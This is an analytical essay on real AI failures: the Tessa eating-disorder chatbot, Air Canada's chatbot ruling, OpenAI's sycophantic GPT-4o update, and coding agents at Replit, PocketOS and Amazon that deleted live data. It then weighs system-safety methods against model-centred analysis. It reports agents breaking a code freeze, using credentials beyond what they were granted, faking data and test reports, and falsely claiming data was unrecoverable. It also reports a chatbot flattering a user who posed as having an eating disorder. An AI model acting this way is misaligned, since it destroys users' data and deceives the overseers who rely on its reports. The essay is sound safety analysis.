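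*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial of the scripted version of Tessa with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen 0.19 standard deviations further among women with access to Tessa than among women on a waiting list, a small effect. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high in the Tessa group (odds ratio 2.13, 95 percent confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Depression and anxiety did not differ detectably between the groups. A psychiatrist who advised NEDA told MDedge that a waiting list is a weak comparison because it can't show whether Tessa works better than another form of help.

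NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. The lead researcher, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, had said that NEDA would offer it to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as to those at risk. But the Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that NEDA did not offer it to people deemed to have an eating disorder. If Fitzsimmons-Craft's account is right, NEDA was using Tessa for people unlike those in the trial before anyone changed the software.

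### The closing of the helpline

For more than 20 years NEDA had also run a helpline, which nearly 70,000 people used in 2022. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and that many came from people in crisis, whom the volunteers were not trained to help. Staff could not respond immediately to 46 percent of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for an answer. Managers also worried about legal liability and insurance costs.

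On 27 March 2023 the helpline's staff won certification for their union. Four days later NEDA told them it would close the service and lay them off. NEDA denies that the union had anything to do with the decision.

The parties also dispute whether Tessa was meant to replace the helpline. In a recorded call on 31 March, the chair of NEDA's board told staff that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa" expected around 1 June. After the chatbot failed, NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told VentureBeat (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023) that NEDA had never intended it as a replacement. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the recording, though NEDA may well have had reasons to close the helpline regardless of Tessa.

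The closure mattered to Tessa's safety because it probably changed who used the chatbot and what they asked. Fitzsimmons-Craft described Tessa as a course, not an open-ended tool for people who wanted someone to listen. According to The Wall Street Journal, news of the closure drew people to NEDA's website, where many tested Tessa with questions about weight loss and healthy eating. Tessa's original script had little to offer them, but by then the chatbot could generate answers that weren't in it.

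### Who knew that Tessa could write its own answers

Cass ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that in 2022 the company added a generative AI feature for answering questions to its chatbots, including Tessa. This appears to have been a general upgrade for all of Cass's customers, and nobody has described a separate check of whether it suited people at risk of eating disorders.

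The fullest record of the dispute is WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), an NPR report. Combined with the Journal's reporting, it gives these positions:

| | Cass | NEDA | University researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the new feature | Added it in 2022 | Thought the original closed system was still running | Fitzsimmons-Craft said Tessa could not go "off the rails" |
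| Consent | NEDA's contract covered the change | Nobody consulted NEDA, which would have refused | No reported role |
| Complaint of October 2022 | Concerned scripted text | Passed it on | Did not write that text |
| Complaint of early 2023 | Concerned generated text, and came from NEDA | Thompson did not know which event Cass meant | No reported role |

Thompson went further in TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, saying that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". NPR and The Wall Street Journal quote both chief executives but not the contract, so their readers can't tell who is right. Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and NEDA didn't realize that an upgrade could change how Tessa produced its answers.

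There is better evidence that the researchers did not know what had gone wrong. Fitzsimmons-Craft told WIRED (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023) that she did not know how the weight-loss advice had got into Tessa. In KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*, she guessed that there had been a bug or that a feature similar to ChatGPT had been "turned on".

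NEDA had some warning. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder association, complained that Tessa had told her to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". The text soon disappeared. Rauws said it came from the script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. If both are right, someone else had changed the script, and NEDA already had reason to ask Cass what Tessa was running. The complaint from early 2023 would be a stronger warning, but only Rauws has described it, without giving details.

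The knowledge needed to prevent the failure was split among three groups. Cass knew that the software had changed, NEDA knew what not to tell someone with an eating disorder, and the researchers knew how to find bad replies by reading transcripts. The press reports don't mention anyone routinely reading Tessa's conversations after the launch. Time was probably not the obstacle, since at the researchers' earlier pace one person could have read 25,000 messages in about ten hours.

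### The dieting advice and the shutdown

In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specialises in eating disorders, told Tessa that she hated her body and received advice about losing weight in a "healthy and sustainable way".

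Maxwell posted her experience on Instagram. The Daily Dot reported that NEDA's head of communications commented that it was "a flat out lie". According to Maxwell, the official deleted the comments after asking for screenshots. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell had supplied the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down. Sharp, Torous and West point out in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (2023) that members of the public had to raise the alarm on social media.

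Thompson initially attributed much of the trouble to "bad actors trying to trick Tessa". She told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600 percent the week before, and that only 0.1 percent of more than 25,000 messages had been "off". People were certainly testing the chatbot, but Maxwell and Conason got bad answers without tricking it. The percentage is also a poor measure of the risk to someone who asked about weight. It corresponds to about 25 messages. If, hypothetically, only 500 of the 25,000 messages answered open questions about food or weight, and all 25 bad ones were among them, 5 percent of those answers would have been bad.

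Cass defended the feature by saying that it drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers, both of which may be true. Maxwell said that the advice might sound benign to most people, but that its focus on weight loss makes it dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. A vendor that checked the feature for medical accuracy might have passed it, because the danger depended on who was asking.

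At least one bad reply seems not to have come from the new feature. Maxwell told the New Statesman (2023) about a user who wrote of wanting to die and received a reply that began "It's great to hear you're doing well". This closely resembles a line Chan and colleagues had recorded from the crisis module years earlier. Their example was a false alarm, but the same canned reassurance would be dangerous in a real crisis. Restoring the old script would probably not have removed that reassurance.

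*Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) proposes a filter that blocks terms such as "calorie deficit" and has a language model check each answer before the user sees it. The filter stopped every unsafe request in tests on synthetic prompts. Such a filter would very likely have caught the advice to Maxwell, which was full of numbers and dieting terms. But NEDA had little reason to ask for one, because it believed Tessa could give only prewritten answers. The paper also treats Tessa as purely scripted, which contradicts Cass's own account. Its diagnosis of weak control over vendor changes fits the case better than its explanation of what changed.

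Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. That would have been a sensible condition for the 2022 upgrade too. As Sharp and colleagues argue, trial results for a scripted chatbot cannot be assumed to hold for one that uses AI, or for any AI chatbot after an upgrade.

### Air Canada's chatbot and its web page

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the same website, but that page ruled out applications after travel.

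Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. They still could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

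Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site.

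The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline was in effect relying on its customer to catch the chatbot's mistakes, much as Uber relied on its safety driver, but nobody had told Moffatt to watch for them.

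The ruling is less important than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms without supplying a copy. A better-prepared company might persuade another tribunal that it had taken reasonable care. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the decision an incremental step from earlier law on preprogrammed tools. This seems right, since Rivers's reasoning would apply equally to a misprinted page.

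The ruling held the airline responsible to its customer. It does not divide responsibility between a deployer and a vendor, because the airline was the only defendant and the decision mentions no supplier. Under the same reasoning, not knowing about Cass's upgrade would give NEDA little protection, although NEDA is in another country and was not selling its users anything.

The technical cause remains unknown. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal did not need to know to decide the claim. A generative model may have generated a false 90-day rule. An employee may have written a wrong answer, or a correct one that nobody revised when the policy changed. The conversation took place 19 days before the release of ChatGPT, which makes a prewritten answer somewhat more likely, but generative models were already available to businesses. The case therefore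 does not prove that language models generate false policies, or even that an update caused the error. The cause also affects the repair, since a company can edit a prewritten answer but would have to redesign a generative chatbot or add a check on its output.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

OpenAI both develops and runs ChatGPT, so no contract separated the people who changed the model from those responsible to its users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report on a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

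OpenAI's two accounts are the main evidence. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more detailed. The software developer Simon Willison, who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). The second account is unusually frank, but it is OpenAI's description of its own mistake, and no outside investigator has published a check of it against the company's internal records.

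OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

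An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal rates an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the users' ratings have weight *w*, the total scores are

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The honest response scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. At a weight of 0.1 it scores 0.77 against 0.63, but at 0.4 it scores 0.68 against 0.72. Changing the weight is enough to change which response the training favours, even if both signals stay as accurate as before and users don't change their minds.

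Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. But A/B tests measure things like thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just started using thumbs-up ratings to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in such a test. Spending data gave similar false reassurance about Optum's score.

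Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". Their instructions did not single out sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few people, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

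Changing the reward signals used in training would address the sycophancy, while a stricter release process could also catch faults with other causes. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

With hindsight, the testers were right. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier versions that turned out to be fine, and a company that stopped every launch over a vague feeling would release very little. But this update changed the personality of a product with 500 million weekly users, and a short delay to find out what bothered the testers would have been a minor setback compared with the possible harm.

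OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend and knew by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night, staff quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Who could notice the harm, and who could stop it

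| Case | Able to notice | Able to stop it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Users and outside specialists; NEDA or Cass, by reading conversations | NEDA and Cass | At least five months from the upgrade to the shutdown, but less than a day from Maxwell's screenshots |
| Air Canada | Customers who compared the answer with the web page; staff who handled refund requests | Air Canada | 89 days from the conversation to the airline's admission; date of the correction unknown |
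| GPT-4o | Expert testers before release; users and monitoring staff afterwards | OpenAI | About three days from the start of the release to the first correction |

NEDA and OpenAI stopped the harm quickly once the people in charge accepted that it was real. Most of the delay at NEDA came earlier, while nobody with authority knew what Tessa was telling people. Reddy and Reddy recommend an automatic shutdown, but it would have stopped Tessa less than a day sooner unless it also detected the harm earlier. Regularly reading transcripts might have stopped the harm months earlier.

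Unlike NEDA, OpenAI knew that it had just changed its model and when, so its staff knew what to suspect when complaints arrived. It also had an earlier version to restore. Users had less information, because OpenAI had not announced the update in advance and its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. The company has since promised to announce even subtle changes.

A deployer that depends on a vendor could ask for similar knowledge in its contract: notice of each change, a chance to test it and the right to keep the old version. Rauws said that Cass fixed reported flaws in less than an hour, however, and it could not do so if every correction needed a customer's approval. A workable rule might let the vendor correct individual answers at once but require the customer's consent before changing how the chatbot produces them. A charity that gets its software free may have little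 power to insist on such terms, and even with them it would need someone able to judge the new version.

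## Coding agents that deleted live data

Tessa and ChatGPT could cause harm only through what people read. A coding agent writes programs, runs commands and changes databases, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone reads its output. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language descriptions, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. The evidence is posts and screenshots by SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, and statements by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

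### The deletion at SaaStr

Lemkin was building an application by "vibe coding", which means telling an AI what the software should do and letting it write the code. The problems began on 17 or 18 July (accounts differ). According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had misreported a unit test (a check of one small part of a program).

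Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the database anyway. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and panicked when database queries came back empty, Fortune (2025) reported.

The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored because it had destroyed every version of the database. By 19 July he had tried Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, and it worked. The next day he tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

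Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted live data during development work, and he called the deletion unacceptable. Other details are less certain. SaaStr writes that the agent broke the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. In The Register's account, Lemkin mentions the eleven warnings just after describing a 4,000-record database of fictional people, so the warnings may have been about the fake data instead. The Stack notes that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also doubts that "production", the usual word for software in live use, was the right term for a project only days old.

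### An instruction that nothing enforced

The safety constraint was that nothing should delete live data during the freeze. Lemkin stated it in the conversation, but no other part of the system enforced it, so the database accepted the agent's commands as it had before. Uber's ban on phones had a similar weakness, although Uber had cameras that could have revealed violations.

The agent could reach the live data because Replit used one database for both testing and live use, which SaaStr's team had not known. Developers normally use separate databases because they often clear out test data and start again. With a single database, a command that might have been routine in testing destroyed real records.

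Lemkin also relied on the agent to tell him whether the tests had passed, what had happened to the database and whether he could recover the data. It gave him false information about at least the tests and the recovery. He asked it to rate the severity of its own actions on a 100-point scale. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged its statements.

The Stack is less sympathetic to Lemkin, because Replit's quick-start guide, which he could have checked, said that a rollback would also reverse database changes. But Replit promoted its service with the story of an operations manager who had no coding skills, and such customers are likely to ask the agent before they read the manual.

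Rollback was the protection that worked, and it did not depend on the agent being right about it. Neon, which hosted Replit's development databases, explains that the system saved code and data together at every checkpoint. The shared database may even have helped, because the guide described rollback as covering the development environment, which in this case included the live data.

### What Replit changed

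On 20 July Masad promised to separate development and production databases automatically, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He also said that Replit was fixing the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents and working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Separating the test and live databases is the most important of these changes because it would have protected the live data even if the agent had behaved the same way. Replit now says that the agent cannot modify the production database and can inspect live data only through a read-only copy. But when a user publishes a new version of an app, any changes the agent has made to the test database's structure are also made to the live one. If the agent has removed a column, publishing can delete the live data in it. Replit flags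 such changes, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval, but the user may have chosen Replit because they cannot program.

The change also took time to reach everyone. Some older apps that users had copied from other apps still shared a database with the originals until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the incident.

Better documentation addresses the false statement about rollback. The planning mode gives users a safe way to talk to the agent, though SaaStr doubts that it is a real code freeze. None of these changes addresses the fake data or the misreported test. For those, users need test results from a source other than the agent's summary.

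### The nine-second deletion at PocketOS

The evidence is better for an April 2026 case, because both the customer and its hosting company described it publicly and agree on the command that did the damage. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held live data and recent backups.

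Nobody had given the agent permission to do this for the task. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a deletion request. The token was valid, so Railway's software carried out the request. PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed deletions. An agent can therefore do whatever is allowed by any credential it can find, and a company that reviews only the permissions it deliberately granted will underestimate what the agent can do.

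The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person to notice and intervene, so any protection had to be in place already. Railway let users recover a deleted volume for 48 hours, but only if they had deleted it through its website. Tom's Hardware reported that a deletion request sent directly from a program took effect immediately. Omitting the delay for programs is easier to defend when a programmer has written and checked the commands beforehand than when an agent composes them as it goes. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

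The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so they could have helped with a mistaken edit but not with the deletion of the volume. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand before Railway recovered the data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane put more weight on these surrounding conditions than on the model's decision. He had reason to, since the same request from a careless employee would have done the same damage, but he also had an interest in an explanation that placed much of the responsibility on his supplier.

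### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

Amazon and some of its employees disagree about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

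Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company told the newspaper that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It also said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one region, and that no customer had enquired about it.

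The employees put more weight on the agent and on how engineers used it. One source quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and described the outages as "entirely foreseeable". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but Kiro had its operator's permissions. Its writer also doubted that an engineer would deliberately scrap and rebuild a system just to make a change.

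These accounts are compatible. If the reported facts are right, either narrower permissions or a different choice by the agent would have prevented the outage. Amazon's explanation covers why the deletion was possible. In its public statement, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment, so it did not address why Kiro might have done so. The comparison with other tools is only partly convincing, because an ordinary tool runs a command that a person chose, whereas Kiro reportedly chose its own.

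Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that its managers thought more needed fixing than one employee's settings. Engadget reports that the managers had set a target for 80 percent of developers to use Kiro every week. The target could have encouraged developers to give Kiro difficult work, but nobody has shown that it influenced this case.

The two sides also dispute whether there was a second outage. The Verge links a second outage to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Verge, Amazon also said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something failed inside the company without affecting customers.

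In a later Amazon case, restricting the AI tool's permissions would not have helped, because a person carried out its advice. After several outages of its shopping website in March 2026, Amazon said that one had involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let a user's error spread too far. That is a sensible explanation of the outage's size, but the bad advice was still part of the cause.

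### Mistakes with newer models

Similar mistakes continued in 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Keeping separate databases is evidently not enough if the agent can write to both. An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a deletion that went wrong because of junctions, which are folders that lead to other folders.

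Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products, including some for controlling AI agents, so it benefits from concern about the problem. The count alone doesn't give a failure rate, which would also require the number of tasks agents completed without damage.

### Why the agents took these actions

Permissions, shared databases and misplaced backups explain why one wrong command could do so much harm, but not why the agents issued such commands. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, but a language model's explanation of its own action can be plausible without describing what led to it. The Verge gives a similar warning about the PocketOS incident, since some of the details come from the agent's own account.

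The missing documents may explain why Replit's agent did not know about rollback, but not why it claimed to have destroyed every version instead of saying that it did not know. Reward hacking could explain the fake data and the misreported test, but nobody has published evidence that it happened here.

A company can protect its data without settling these questions, but it still needs to know how often an agent attempts something destructive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does so once in 10,000 tasks, that a company runs 50,000 tasks a month and that access controls stop 99 percent of the attempts. The expected number of harmful deletions is

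50,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × 0.01 = 0.05 a month,

or one every 20 months. Without the controls there would be five a month. A model that made the mistake a tenth as often would, without controls, still cause one every two months. Improving both reduces the harm further than improving either alone.

An agent that must ask before every action is slow, and its requests can cause alert fatigue. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, and to make as many actions as possible reversible.

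### Records an investigator would need

None of these cases has had an investigation like the NTSB's. Amazon wrote an internal report on the Kiro outage but did not release it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) relies on three news articles, a blog post and Amazon's statement, and gives only an approximate date for the outage. Its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause, based on how the reports present the case rather than on an inquiry.

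For a case like Replit's, an investigator would need at least these records:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What deleted the data, and when? | The database's own log of commands |
| What had the agent been told? | The full conversation and the vendor's standing instructions |
| What did it receive just before acting? | The results of its queries and other tool calls |
| Who or what allowed the action? | Permissions and credentials in force, with their history |
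| What could people see in time to stop it? | Approval requests, warnings and test results shown to the user |
| What could be recovered? | Backup and restore logs |
| Would the agent do it again? | The exact model version and settings, and a copy of the environment |

The database log is especially important because the agent does not write it. The NTSB could check Uber's recorded speeds against Volvo's separate recorders, but Lemkin had mainly the agent's own account. SaaStr calls for audit trails of every action an agent takes.

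With the last of these records, an investigator could give the same model the same task many times and count how often it deleted the database. The investigator could then change one condition at a time, such as the empty query results or the wording of the freeze, to try to find what prompted the deletion. The vendor is best placed to do this because it controls the agent's instructions and settings, but it also has the most to lose from the result.

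## Would studying the model alone have found these causes?

Running Replit's agent many times to see what prompts a deletion would be model-centred analysis, while asking why the agent could reach live data is system analysis. Advocates of system analysis claim it finds causes that people who study only the model will miss. The cases give this claim some support, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

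### The case against looking only at the model

The first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts published in early 2025, defined an AI system's safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) objects that this describes the reliability of a component, not safety in Leveson's sense. He had already applied Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

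Dobbe argues that a reliable model may still be unsafe, and that an unreliable one may be safe enough. Accurate face recognition, for example, can help malicious people persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but crews get new measurements and train for sudden changes. If Dobbe is right, people who study only the model will overlook some dangers and worry about faults that harm nobody. The first version of Epic's sepsis model may be an example, since it ranked patients badly at Michigan but its alerts helped speed up treatment at MetroHealth.

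Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. This claim is harder to accept, because if a model cannot be safe in isolation, it cannot be unsafe in isolation either. His better argument is that general-purpose systems are used in more complex settings, which have more hazards.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more moderately that good results on tests of bias, robustness or alignment are necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. They compare AI companies with the organisations behind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where people knew of hazards and did not act on them. Some of their AI examples have weak support. For instance, they write that the developers of the healthcare risk score were explicitly concerned about bias, but the only source they cite in that passage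 is the 2019 audit, which is poor evidence of what the developers were thinking.

The best-known slogan for this view comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is a phishing email, which may look just like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model writing the email is never given. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so they want most defences placed elsewhere, such as in email scanners.

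Applying the slogan to accidents stretches it. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents, bias and reward hacking. They also think studying models makes sense when people rely on a flawed model for medical or legal advice, which is close to what happened with Tessa.

### What alignment research already covers

An alignment researcher could reply that this criticism targets a narrow version of the field. Misspecified goals and weak oversight are among the field's oldest subjects, and they describe the failures of the healthcare risk score and the sycophantic GPT-4o quite well. The field also includes work on organisational risk. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams (2021) combined principles from AI safety with two theories of how organisations cause or avoid accidents. Dobbe acknowledges that the International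 AI Safety Report discusses competitive pressure, the gap between what companies and governments know, and even system safety.

The report mentions organisational risk, but Dobbe points out that its executive summary and recommendations leave out system safety, and that it deals mainly with technical ways to reduce risk.

The reply also changes what is being compared. If model-centred analysis includes asking how a company approves its releases, it misses very little, but only because the term now covers almost everything. If the term means analysis of the model alone, it covers a wrong objective but not a careless release process.

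It may not matter much for preventing harm who gets credit for finding a cause. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. That seems right, but it leaves open how an organisation should divide a limited budget between the two.

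### CAST and 100 AI incidents

The largest attempt to apply a formal accident-analysis method to AI failures is Walsh and Schulker's *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They took their cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had classified some of these incidents, and Walsh and Schulker used its labels to select 100 in which an AI system played a meaningful part and somebody suffered a tangible harm or narrowly escaped one. They do not state whether these were all the qualifying incidents or a sample.

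They found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. These occurred mainly with AI systems that move, such as cars, often because the machine came too close to something. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common, mostly when software that supports decisions in courts, workplaces and social services led to an unjustified penalty or withheld a benefit.

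Sorting incidents by loss and hazard is only the start of a CAST analysis. Walsh and Schulker present the later step, an examination of each controller, for one incident, the healthcare risk score:

| Controller | Part in the harm | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted cost | Could not see how the model worked; had no feedback on its effects |
| Engineers | Chose cost as the label | Knew little of the medical and social setting; had no better measure; had no feedback |
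| Doctors | Did not assign some patients with complex needs | Model assigned patients automatically; doctors trusted it or shared its bias |

Walsh and Schulker propose four remedies. Medical experts and a more diverse group should review the design. Engineers should choose a different label, such as the number of active chronic conditions. The health system should publish anonymised results so that others can monitor them. It should also consider giving the model a different role, such as advising doctors or auditing their decisions. They warn that this last remedy would work only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

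The remedies are sensible, but the analysis is weak evidence that CAST finds causes that a study of the model would miss. The analysis took the racial disparity from the earlier audit, whose researchers had already tested a new label. CAST added explanations of why people acted as they did, but Walsh and Schulker cite no interviews to support them. They also advise counting chronic conditions instead of using cost, which conflicts with their explanation that engineers had no better measure of need.

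### What news reports leave out

CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reports that the AI Incident Database had indexed more than 1,200 incidents by 2025. Most of the database's information about these incidents comes from journalists, so an incident is likely to be missing if nobody noticed the harm or thought it newsworthy.

Uneven news coverage can reverse the apparent order of risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems injure 50 people in a year and wrongly deny benefits to 1,000. If journalists report 80 percent of the injuries and 2 percent of the denials, a database built from news reports will contain 40 injuries and 20 denials. Injuries will look twice as common as denials, even though there were 20 times as many denials. The finding that death and injury were among the most frequent losses in the 100 incidents may therefore reflect what journalists cover as much as the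 harm AI systems cause.

News reports also rarely include what an analyst needs to compare the two approaches: the model version, the tests the developer ran before release, and what the people in charge believed. If an article doesn't mention a test, the developer may have skipped it, or the reporter may not have known about it. Counting how many articles blame the model and how many blame the company would measure how journalists explain failures.

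A formal reporting system could collect more. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes seven choices in designing such a system, including its purpose and who submits the reports. The paper counts near misses as well as events that caused harm, which matters because near misses seldom make the news. But compulsory reports can be incomplete too, as Cruise's were.

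### Safety engineering applied to machine learning

Rismani and colleagues interviewed practitioners in 2022, and some were willing to explore STPA only if they could see concrete evidence of how it worked and what results it produced. Three later studies provide worked examples.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), to software that generates images from text. In FMEA, an analyst goes through the parts or steps of a system and identifies how each can fail. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. The researchers drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who develop or evaluate such software.

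For the preparation of training data, FMEA produced 22 possible failures and STPA produced 22 unsafe actions. The two lists overlapped a lot. Both included the risk that a filter meant to remove foreign words would also remove new English ones. Since new words often come from marginalised groups, the software might then fail to recognise words used by artists from those groups. Only STPA identified the risk that the ethics team would send its requirements to the product team too late.

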